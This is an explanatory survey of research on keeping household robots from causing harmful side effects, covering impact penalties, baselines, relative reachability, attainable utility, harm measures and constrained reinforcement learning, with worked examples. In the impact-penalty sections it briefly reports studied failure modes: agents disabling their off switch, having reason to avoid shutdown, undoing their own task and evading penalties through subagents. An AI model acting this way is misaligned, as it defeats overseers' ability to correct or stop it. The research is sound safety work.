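# Designing robots to avoid harmful side effects during harmless tasks

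## What a side effect is and why a robot's body makes it hard to avoid

Household robots can do harm while carrying out harmless instructions. In robotics and artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change to the surroundings that the task did not require. Most research concerns unintended, harmful side effects, such as a cracked glass or water in a laptop. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses the stock example of a vase. An indoor robot's only objective is to reduce its distance to a destination. A vase stands in the way, and the robot breaks it because nothing in its objective concerns vases. Companies have begun to offer robots for homes. In *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, Frandino (2026) reported for Reuters on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots as a cleaning service, in the cluttered rooms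 where earlier automation struggled.

### How a correct policy breaks a vase

Engineers usually describe a robot's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the robot can take, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward, the number a learning robot uses to measure how well it is doing. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, for choosing the robot's next action from what it senses. An optimal policy collects the most reward on average.

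Suppose the robot earns 10 points on arrival and loses 1 point for every step. The straight route takes five steps and goes through the vase, while the detour takes seven. The straight route scores 5 and the detour scores 3, so the optimal policy breaks the vase to save two steps. More training would not help, because the policy already solves the problem the designer wrote down. Deducting more than 2 points for a broken vase would make the detour optimal, but the designer would have to think of the vase in advance.

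Some designers track damage as a number separate from the reward, called the cost. If a single number combines the two, a large enough reward for the task can outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. Tracking them separately lets the designer cap the expected damage, however large the reward is.

A real robot also has to work without ever seeing the full state of the room. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) therefore treat household tasks in *OopsieVerse* as partially observable MDPs, in which the robot receives camera images and other readings instead of the state itself. They also point out that in most existing simulators, the state, the reward and the conditions for ending a run track only whether the robot has completed the task, and not whether it has damaged anything.

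Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Developers train most of these models to imitate recorded demonstrations, so there may be no written reward that omits the vase. Instead, the gap is in the training data. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers mostly collect expert demonstrations that succeeded, so the data contain few examples of things going wrong. Benchmarks also tend to miss the problem, because they typically count a run as a success if the right object ends up in the right place, even if the robot smashed something on the way. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this outcome "unsafe success".

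### Two definitions

The best-known statement of the problem is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which imagines a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The paper treats a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unrelated to the goal. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so a robot that optimizes it may do major damage for a tiny gain on the task. According to the paper, the designer meant something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines a side effect more briefly, as a change that the system's actions make and that the objective did not specify.

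A side effect doesn't have to be harmful under this definition. Amodei and colleagues conceded that people care about damage to their interests, and that a side effect everyone likes doesn't need to be avoided. They still worried about change in general because the present state of a room may well reflect what its owners want, so an arbitrary disruption is more likely to make it worse than better.

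A research group around Sandhya Saisubramanian uses a narrower definition, in which negative side effects are the "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects" of a robot's actions. Whether an effect is undesired is a human judgment, which can come in degrees. In one of Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations, breaking a vase on a carpet is a mild side effect and breaking one on a hard floor is a severe one. "Unmodeled" means that the effect arises because the robot's model of the world leaves something out. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a robot that pushes a box to a goal as fast as it can. Its model contains everything it needs for pushing boxes but nothing about rugs, so it dirties a rug by pushing the box over it.

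"Immediate" is the most debatable of the three words. It excludes delayed harm, such as when a robot sets a bottle too near the edge of a shelf and the bottle falls a minute later. The restriction suits experiments because an observer can label each action as it happens. The 2016 definition, which is limited to unintended harm, is more useful for robots in homes because it includes the falling bottle.

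### Why nobody can list every forbidden outcome

Amodei and colleagues doubted that designers could prevent side effects by listing everything a robot must not do, because a robot told not to break a vase can still short out a socket or damage the walls. *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the example of a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats but may be unable to avoid ants if it works outdoors. A complete list would therefore also need exceptions. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) makes the more general point that any model of a complex real-world setting leaves something out, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it.

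A list of objects also doesn't capture the circumstances that can make the same act harmless or harmful. Luo and colleagues point out that a robot may do no damage by putting a hammer into a bin with something fragile, depending on the hammer's path, its clearance and where it comes to rest. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chainsaw, which a demolition robot may reasonably pick up to cut through a table leg but a robot butler clearing the dining table should leave alone.

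Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to produce the list by machine. They had AI models generate written rules on a large scale from scenes containing hazards, then measured how often a model's verdict on whether an instruction was undesirable matched human opinion. With the best generated rules, the two agreed 84.3% of the time, so roughly one verdict in six still differed from people's judgment. The test used questions about pictures and texts, with no robot in motion, and newer models may well do better.

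A prohibition also has to change how the robot moves. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) describes tests of the VLA model π0.5 on a physical arm in five household scenarios, with 50 trials for each instruction that contained a prohibition. A version of the model adapted only to affirmative instructions succeeded in 91.6% of ordinary trials but only 12.4% of those with a prohibition. Retraining raised success with the prohibition from 1 to 50 out of 50 trials in a storage task, and from 4 to 47 in a laundry task. A robot can evidently learn to follow a stated prohibition, but this doesn't help with prohibitions that nobody thought to state.

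Knocking over furniture is bad in almost any job, as Amodei and colleagues noted, so a robot that learns to avoid damage in one task might also avoid it in the next. This is the main argument for a general remedy over a separate fix for each task.

### What a physical body adds

A simulation can be reset after a robot fails, but a real kitchen cannot. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, stress that cancelling a task or switching to another does not undo what the robot has already done, and that a robot which abandons a request halfway may still be holding a full container. The lack of a reset matters most when a robot learns by trial and error, because mistakes are part of the method. In Amodei and colleagues' example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an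 electrical outlet.

Stopping can also be unsafe. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid's motion into account, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. The experiment covered a single trajectory of an arm on a fixed base, but it suggests why a robot needs to know what it is carrying. The gentler stop took only 0.14 seconds longer, but the robot must have that extra time when somebody steps in front of it.

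A self-driving car can treat nearly every contact as a failure, but a robot that tidies or cooks has to touch things all the time. Any rule about contact must therefore specify which objects may touch. In the simulated tasks of Luo and colleagues, the gripper has to touch the object named in the instruction, but that object may not touch a protected item nearby. Harm can also pass from one object to another. In one scene, the robot must put a coffee can on a plate, but the can is holding up a bottle, which falls if the robot goes straight for the can. Tsai and colleagues imagine a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm moves the lamp along a collision-free path, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table.

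According to Balaji and colleagues, the three common sources of household damage are force, temperature and liquid. Objects differ in how much of each they tolerate. In the researchers' simulator, every object starts with a health value of 100 and loses health only when the load on it exceeds that object's threshold, so a grip that a saucepan withstands can break an egg. The type of force also matters, since a paper cup typically survives a drop better than a squeeze.

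Some harm appears only after the robot has finished. An orange released too high above a plate may meet the goal for a moment and then roll away, so Luo and colleagues keep their simulator running for five seconds after each completed task. Five seconds would be too short to catch the harm in one of Tsai and colleagues' thought experiments, in which a robot wipes up paint, is interrupted while rinsing the cloth, and later wipes a light-colored chair with it. A robot may also lack the sensors to detect a harm. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot without a sense of smell cannot tell that the milk it is about to serve has gone bad.

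### Physical and semantic safety

Safety in robotics has traditionally meant physical safety, which Sinha and colleagues define as avoiding an unsafe set of physical states. For example, a vehicle must not collide, an arm must not drop its load, and a machine working beside a person must not press too hard. Engineers can define such a set mathematically, and decades of work have produced methods with strong guarantees for avoiding it.

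Semantic safety depends on what things are and what they mean. Sinha and colleagues list failures such as giving peanuts to a person with an allergy, giving a whole blueberry to a one-year-old, and forgetting a blanket on top of a space heater. A robot could not tell from the blueberry's position or speed that it is dangerous.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a robot arm that carries an object across a table and over a laptop. This is safe if the object is a dry sponge but not if it is a cup of water, which could spill, even though the arm follows the same path and touches nothing in either case. The danger lies in the empty space above the laptop, which a program that checks only for collisions would not avoid. Existing safety filters, which correct a robot's motions as it moves, generally rely on someone having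 already specified the unsafe region, but for semantic hazards like this one, specifying that region is a large part of the problem.

The two kinds of safety overlap, since a spilled cup does physical damage. Sinha and colleagues place hazards on a spectrum with two axes: how much the judgment depends on context, and how long the harm takes to occur. The blanket on the heater is extreme on both. They leave open whether one set of methods can cover the whole spectrum.

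One taxonomy divides the risks from generalist robots, which accept open-ended instructions, into three branches. Contextual hazards consist of physical and semantic hazards. Misalignment covers behavior that violates people's values even though the user meant well. Some side effects belong in this branch, such as when a robot forms a sensible plan to pick up a bag of chips but crushes the chips in its grip. The third branch, adversarial actors, covers people who misuse a robot or attack its software.

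Misuse is a different problem from accidents, which Amodei and colleagues defined as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design. To prevent accidents, a designer can study ordinary homes and requests, but a defense against misuse has to withstand someone looking for its weak points. The distinction is not always clear. Sinha and colleagues mention users who try a mildly unsafe request without meaning harm, and Tsai and colleagues note that unfamiliar situations, faulty components and attacks can all trigger the same failures.

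### Methods and kinds of evidence

Six families of methods address the accidents. Impact penalties deduct from the reward when the robot changes the world, measured against a baseline such as what would have happened had it done nothing. Cost limits require expected total damage to stay below a set level. Safe exploration restricts what a robot may try while it is still learning. Cautious planning picks motions that leave a margin for errors in what the robot senses or predicts. Runtime filters check each action a policy proposes and change it as little as possible to keep it safe. Learning from human feedback infers a penalty from people's approvals, corrections or demonstrations. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein add the option of having a person move the rug, which leaves the robot's model unchanged. This can help where no change in the robot's behavior would, such as when rug covers the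 whole floor, but they propose it only for side effects that are a nuisance, not dangerous.

The evidence ranges from the most controlled to the most lifelike. Mathematical proofs cover every case that meets their assumptions, but a real kitchen may not meet them. In small simulated worlds, often simple grids, researchers can trace why a method succeeds or fails. Household simulators and benchmarks add realistic objects and many more runs, though they detect only the damage that someone programmed them to detect. Trials on physical robots involve real friction and real liquids. These trials are usually few because, as Sinha and colleagues observe, testing safety in the real world is itself unsafe, slow and costly. Approval tests check a product against fixed limits, such as a maximum contact force. Records of robots in use come from actual homes and people, but they include only the damage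 that somebody noticed and reported.

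## How impact penalties are defined and what can be proved about them

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built the impact penalty into the robot's total reward at each step:

total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the robot's action and r is the task reward. The baseline b is the state that the real one is compared with. The deviation measure d turns the difference between them into a number, and λ (lambda) sets how much that number counts. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reports that most proposals fit this form, so the arguments about impact penalties are mostly about b, d and λ.

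Suppose a robot earns 10 by taking a short route and breaking a vase, or 9 by taking a long route and breaking nothing. If d is 1 for a broken vase and 0 otherwise, the short route is worth 10 − λ after the penalty and the long one is worth 9, so the robot takes the long route once λ exceeds 1. At λ = 0.5 it still breaks the vase, because 9.5 is greater than 9. In this example somebody decided that a broken vase counts as 1, but a general penalty has to produce such a number without anyone specifying vases.

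Penalizing side effects is more flexible than banning them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A rule against irreversible changes would forbid this, but a penalty allows it if the reward for the omelette is high enough.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, s₀. It works well if only the robot changes the room, but it also penalizes the robot for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. A penalty that is sensitive to this loss then rises, so the robot does better by taking the dish off the belt. This failure, called interference, could give a home robot a reason to stop someone from eating a sandwich.

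The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that imagined world too, so the robot gains nothing by preventing it. This baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In another of the researchers' simulations, a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after the rescue the real world differs from the baseline at every step, and the robot keeps receiving a penalty. If the penalty is 1 per step and 15 steps remain, the robot can avoid almost 15 in penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, while keeping the reward it has already collected. Undoing one's own effects in this way is called offsetting.

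*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline compares the result of the robot's last action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that one step. The robot is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward. Putting the vase back would bring a new penalty, so the robot no longer has a reason to do it.

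In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time the vase is about to hit the ground, it would break even if the robot did nothing, so the robot is never penalized. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would happen if the robot did nothing from that point on. The method compares a rollout from the real state with one from the baseline state. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later steps, giving distant ones less weight.

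Rollouts can penalize a robot for setting up a delayed harm without giving it an incentive to prevent that harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a robot that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this and penalizes the robot for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the robot is outside, the vase will break by default, so the robot has no incentive to turn back. The ordinary inaction baseline, which led the robot to destroy the rescued vase, gives the right result here. Under that baseline the door stays shut and the vase survives, so closing the door reduces the penalty.

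Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, proposed keeping the ordinary inaction baseline and changing the task reward. The robot would earn its reward only in states where the task remains done, so putting the vase back on the belt would forfeit the reward. Lindner and colleagues raised three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh other side effects.
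- Many tasks have no state that marks them as complete.
- A robot that keeps earning after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off.

They suggested using a causal model to distinguish the consequences of the task, such as the rescued vase, from the means, such as the open door. The robot could then undo only the means. They had no version of this for tasks without a clear goal state, and considered the problem of offsetting unsolved.

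Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. A penalty that uses the crash as its baseline wouldn't count coffee spilled in the car. Robots that carry things have a similar problem. The arm in Tsai and colleagues' experiment spilled water when it stopped abruptly, and if the baseline already includes a spill, the penalty gives the robot no reason to avoid one. A designer could use a gentle stop as the baseline instead, but would have to work out what counts as gentle for each load.

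### Measuring the difference

One measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Reachability is defined as

R(x; y) = the highest achievable expected value of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps from state x to state y, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, usually just below 1. The unreachability penalty is d = 1 − R(s; b). If γ is 0.9 and the robot needs three steps to restore the baseline, R is 0.9³ = 0.729 and the penalty is 0.271. If the robot can never restore it, R is 0 and the penalty is 1.

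Every irreversible change receives the maximum penalty of 1. The future-task paper points out that breaking an egg would therefore be penalized as much as setting the kitchen on fire. Once the robot has cracked the first egg for an omelette, further damage adds nothing to its penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability instead counts how many possible states the robot has put out of reach:

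d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in the set S, and |S| is the number of states. Each term is the loss in x's reachability compared with the baseline, and the "max" makes gains count as zero. A world that consists only of two vases, each either intact or broken, has four states, all of them reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves two reachable states, so (with γ = 1) the penalty is 2/4. Breaking the other leaves one and raises the penalty to 3/4, so the second break is penalized too.

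Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. These are extra reward functions that the robot doesn't pursue but whose achievability it should preserve. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use a simple version:

penalty = (1/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

There are n auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the robot could expect to earn on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

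This can be applied to the two routes by treating each route as a single action and choosing two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and fetching a book from a shelf near the destination. If the robot did nothing, it could earn, say, 0.8 on the flowers and 0.6 on the book. After the short route, it could earn 0 on the flowers because the vase is broken, and 0.7 on the book because the shelf is closer. After the long route, it could earn 0.7 on the flowers because the vase is intact but farther away, and again 0.7 on the book.

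Short route: (|0 − 0.8| + |0.7 − 0.6|) / 2 = 0.45

Long route: (|0.7 − 0.8| + |0.7 − 0.6|) / 2 = 0.10

The total rewards are 10 − 0.45λ and 9 − 0.10λ, so the robot takes the long route once λ exceeds 1/0.35, or about 2.9. If λ exceeds 90, even the long route has a negative total reward and the robot stays put. Neither auxiliary goal is about breaking vases, but the result depends on one of them being a goal that can only be achieved with the vase. If the condition of the vase affected neither goal, both routes could carry the same penalty and no value of λ would protect the vase.

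Turner and colleagues chose their auxiliary goals at random, and in small grid worlds as few as five were enough. Their explanation is that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, since damage interferes with many goals at once. This is plausible for a blocked corridor but less obvious for a family photograph, which a robot could destroy while remaining able to do most other things.

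The 2019 version also counts gains in ability as impact, because people must be able to switch the robot off and correct it. If doing nothing would lead to a shutdown, a robot that hides keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues found in simulation that some penalties on losses alone let the agent disable its off switch, but they also noted that penalizing gains can get in the way of useful change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative changes. This seems reasonable for a robot that cannot obstruct its off switch.

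### What the proofs cover

The future-task method gives the robot a bonus for preserving its ability to do other jobs later. In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one possible outcome, the bonus is

bonus = β · D · Σ F(i) · γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ)

F(i) is the probability that the next job will be job i. The robot would need nᵢ steps to complete that job from its current state, and n′ᵢ steps from the baseline state. The baseline state is the one the robot would have reached by following a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. The weight β has the same role as λ, and D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that.

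Using the larger of the two step counts prevents interference. Suppose a future job needs the sushi, γ is 0.9, and a robot that grabbed the dish could complete the job in two steps. Without a baseline, grabbing the dish would add 0.9² = 0.81 to the sum, before weighting. With a baseline, the customer has eaten the sushi in the comparison world, so n′ is infinite, the contribution is 0, and the robot gains nothing by taking the dish.

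The proof generalizes this example. Krakovna and colleagues say there is an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy would collect a larger bonus than the default policy. For every job, max(n, n′) is at least n′. Since γ is below 1, γ^max(n, n′) is at most γ^n′, which is what the default policy would earn. This holds for each job at each step, so it also holds for the total. No policy can collect a larger total bonus than the default policy, so there is no incentive to interfere.

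The argument fails when chance is involved. An appendix to the longer version of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The robot should not interfere in those cases, but should avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. It would need to compare its effects with what was going to happen on that occasion, not with an average. In a simulator, a programmer can do this by replaying the same random numbers. According to the paper, it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

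Even in a deterministic world, the theorem covers only interference. It doesn't show that a robot with a task will spare the vase, because that depends on whether β is large enough relative to the task reward. Turner and colleagues proved that a standard learning algorithm converges when their own penalty is included. This means the robot's estimates eventually settle, but the resulting policy may still be harmful.

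### Good changes, bad changes and the size of λ

None of these measures directly represents whether people would welcome a change. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant run by an AI system whose penalty depends on the mass of waste it releases. The system prefers a reaction that produces some toxic waste to one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low value risks a toxic release. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

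In the comments on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that a penalty needs some understanding of what things are, because killing a pedestrian is terrible and startling a pigeon is fine. Vika replied that measures based on options already separate these cases, since killing the pedestrian eliminates more options. Turner agreed that such measures could help a lot, but thought that knowledge of meaning would be needed for effects that depend on people's values or happen far from the agent. For example, a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never affect what the agent can achieve. Vika also doubted that designers could do without such knowledge entirely, and suggested that agents might learn it from how people have arranged the world. For household robots, Vika and Turner thus concede much of the criticism, since a robot may lose few options by causing a semantic hazard, such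 as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

Choosing λ can also be hard. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high value and lowering it until the robot does something useful. This works easily in the two-route example, because any value between 2.9 and 90 gives the right result. But if the long route also requires moving a heavy chair, which raises its penalty from 0.10 to 0.40, the robot takes that route only when λ is between 20 and 22.5. A designer who tries 35, 25 and 15 will see the robot stay still at the first two values and break the vase at the third. Lindner and colleagues warned of this jump from inaction to unsafe behavior.

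The original attainable-utility formula has a stricter limit. It divides the penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals when the robot does nothing. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, completing the task gave a reward of 1 and ended the run, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero. The ratio was then 1, so finishing gave a net reward of 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

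*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts λ automatically after each observed loss and proves a bound on the long-run average loss. However, a robot using this approach might have to break some things before it became careful enough.

Chaotic surroundings make the problem worse because small movements can eventually lead to large differences, so every action looks like a major impact. Lindner and colleagues point out that a robot with better predictions would notice more of these differences and have a stronger incentive to do nothing. One proposed solution is to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures, but they knew of no implementation of it when they wrote.

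### Requirements for use outside a simulation

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri judged relative reachability, attainable utility and future tasks against three requirements. A method should offer guarantees before its first use in the real world, work when the system can't observe everything, and permit large changes when they are necessary. They concluded that no method met all three requirements. They were mainly concerned with very powerful AI and ran no experiments, but most of their argument also applies to household robots.

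Their strongest point is that the penalty is unreliable at first, because all three methods rely on values that the robot has to learn. Values learned in a simulator may be wrong for a real kitchen, and a robot that learns in the kitchen may cause damage until it has learned them. Schimpf and Fluri credit the attainable-utility method with some theoretical guarantees, but say that the future-tasks method has only empirical support. This overlooks the proof about interference, although that proof assumes exact values and so doesn't help a robot that is still learning them.

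They also found that the future-task bonus can disappear. Suppose that in the imagined world where the robot does nothing, another agent destroys almost everything. Hardly any future task is then possible from the baseline state, so the bonus is close to zero whatever the real robot does. Their example is a hostile AI, but a toddler could cause the same problem. If the child would have pulled down a shelf of glasses and the robot's presence happens to prevent it, the bonus gives the robot no incentive to avoid breaking the glasses itself. Turner and Multicore, in *Impact Regularization*, point to related work on how an AI can get around current penalties by acting through a subagent.

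The third requirement conflicts with the purpose of a penalty, because a robot may need to make a large change, such as pulling a burning pan off the stove. One commenter suggested that the robot stop and ask a person whenever its task seems to require a large impact. Someone replied that almost every decision involves some conflict, so the robot might ask constantly. The commenter then proposed that the robot learn to predict the answers and ask only when unsure, but the respondent doubted that anyone could set a sensible confidence threshold. The idea seems workable for a home robot with a short list of tasks, except in emergencies like the pan fire, which may leave no time to ask.

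### Counting harm to people instead of change

A different approach ignores changes to the world and considers whether someone ends up worse off. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm by comparing the outcome of an action a with the outcome of a reference action a′ for the same person. The harm rate in situation x is

HR(x; a, a′) = the probability that Y(a) < Y(a′), given x

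where Y(a) is how well the person would do under action a. The robot's reward is then Y(a) − β · HR, with β setting the weight of harm. A second measure, the harm value, also counts how much worse off people are.

This can differ sharply from maximizing the average outcome. In the paper's example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the treatments leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29, and only a quarter of the treatments do harm. The approach also handles the chemical plant example, since releasing oxygen makes nobody worse off. But it assumes that someone can measure how well people are doing, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

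A deeper difficulty is that nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person. Li and colleagues therefore assume a correlation, ρ (rho), between the two. In their bell-curve model, if action a is better by 1 on average and each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the harm rate is about 24% when ρ is 0, 16% when it is 0.5 and 1% when it is 0.9. The observed data would look identical in all three cases. The researchers acknowledge that ρ cannot be estimated from data and recommend trying a range of values.

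They also proved that, with enough data and under several further assumptions, the harm caused by the learned policy approaches that of the best policy for the chosen β. That best policy may still cause some harm in exchange for better outcomes, so the result doesn't cap harm. In a test on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, one setting reduced the estimated harm rate from 0.268 to 0.081 and the average outcome from 6.06 to 5.11. The paper includes no tests on robots.

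Choosing a reference action is similar to choosing a baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) stresses that the default action need not be inaction, but gives no general method for choosing it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a default utility, a number that represents how good an outcome ought to be. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes counterfactual accounts, in which a decision harms someone who would otherwise have been better off, from causal ones, in which the decision must cause the harm. If a robot breaks a vase a second before the cat would have knocked it over, the robot does no harm under a counterfactual account, because the owner would have lost the vase anyway. The robot can still be responsible under a causal account, and the owner would probably agree.

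### What a physical robot could not compute

Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. If a room contains 20 objects and each can be in 10 places, there are 10²⁰ states and 10⁴⁰ pairs, before counting broken objects. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact measure was impractical beyond simple grids and suggested using a sample of representative states. A sample might not include the state that matters, such as one with the vase intact.

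A robot also can't observe the baseline, so it has to guess what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. The experiments used a perfect model of what happens when the robot does nothing, but at home the robot would need to predict people, pets and drafts. Errors in these predictions build up over time, and Schimpf and Fluri argue that this is worst for the future-task method because its baseline runs from the very start. The robot also can't see the full present state.

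The attainable-utility method avoids the list of states, but it needs the best achievable value of each auxiliary goal, which in practice a neural network estimates. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli needed only one auxiliary goal in a simulated world with billions of states. To create that goal, their agent moved at random for 100,000 steps. A robot arm that did the same in a real kitchen could cause much of the damage that the penalty is meant to prevent.

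## What can be proved about cost limits and safe exploration

With a cost limit, the designer doesn't have to choose a weight such as λ, but states how much damage is acceptable and lets an algorithm find the weight. The usual framework is the constrained MDP, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define as an MDP with one or more costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is

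maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. As with rewards, a discount factor γ usually gives later costs less weight.

Suppose a broken vase has a cost of 1 for the robot that earns 5 by breaking the vase and 3 by going around it. If the cost limit d is 0.1, the best policy breaks the vase in 10% of runs and earns 3.2 on average. It does this because the shortcut earns more reward and the limit allows it. Setting d to 0 would stop this, but tasks that involve chance may have no useful policy with an expected cost of exactly zero.

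### Adjusting the price of damage

The Lagrangian method subtracts ν (nu) times the cost from the reward and adjusts this multiplier as the robot learns:

new ν = max(0, ν + α · (J_C − d))

The multiplier rises when the cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α is 1, ν starts at 0, and the robot recomputes the best route after every update.

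| Update | ν before | Short route is worth | Detour is worth | Cost | ν after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3 | 1 | 2.7 |

At ν = 2.7 the short route is worth only 2.3, so the robot takes the detour. Each detour lowers ν by 0.1 until it drops below 2 and the robot breaks another vase. From then on it breaks one vase in every ten runs, the rate the budget allows, but it has already broken three in a row before reaching that rate. Achiam and colleagues point out that the method guarantees a policy within the limit only once learning has converged.

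Starting with a high multiplier doesn't fully solve this. In two simple simulations, a starting value of 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the reward. The multiplier can also fall too far before the robot discovers a new, more dangerous behavior. A simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its cost limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update, and then the cost rose faster than the multiplier.

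A fixed multiplier was worse in the same simulation. With the multiplier set to 1, the robot incurred a huge cost, and with it set to 5, the robot never learned to earn any reward. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found that a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well as their own constrained method on a simulated humanoid, but the right value depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

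### Keeping each update close to the limit

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) aims to keep every policy's cost near or below the limit d during training. Running a new policy to measure its cost could cause the damage the limit is meant to prevent, so CPO estimates the cost from runs of the current policy. The estimate is reliable only if the two policies behave similarly, so CPO considers only policies whose average difference from the current one is at most δ (delta). From those with an estimated cost of at most d, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If there are none, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

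Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's true cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The term ε (epsilon) is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy then resumes.

The bound can be very loose. If δ is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is too high to exclude any possible outcome. Reducing the allowed excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005, which would make learning extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues acknowledged that a version with a strict guarantee takes steps that are too small in practice. CPO approximates this version, and they added a safety margin by including the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state in the cost.

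A table in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists CPO as having no guarantee of safety, either during training or afterwards. That seems fair, since a bound on the size of a violation doesn't rule out violations. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) gave CPO a budget of 0.05 falls per run on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot ended up with 0.96 falls per run, so it fell in nearly every run.

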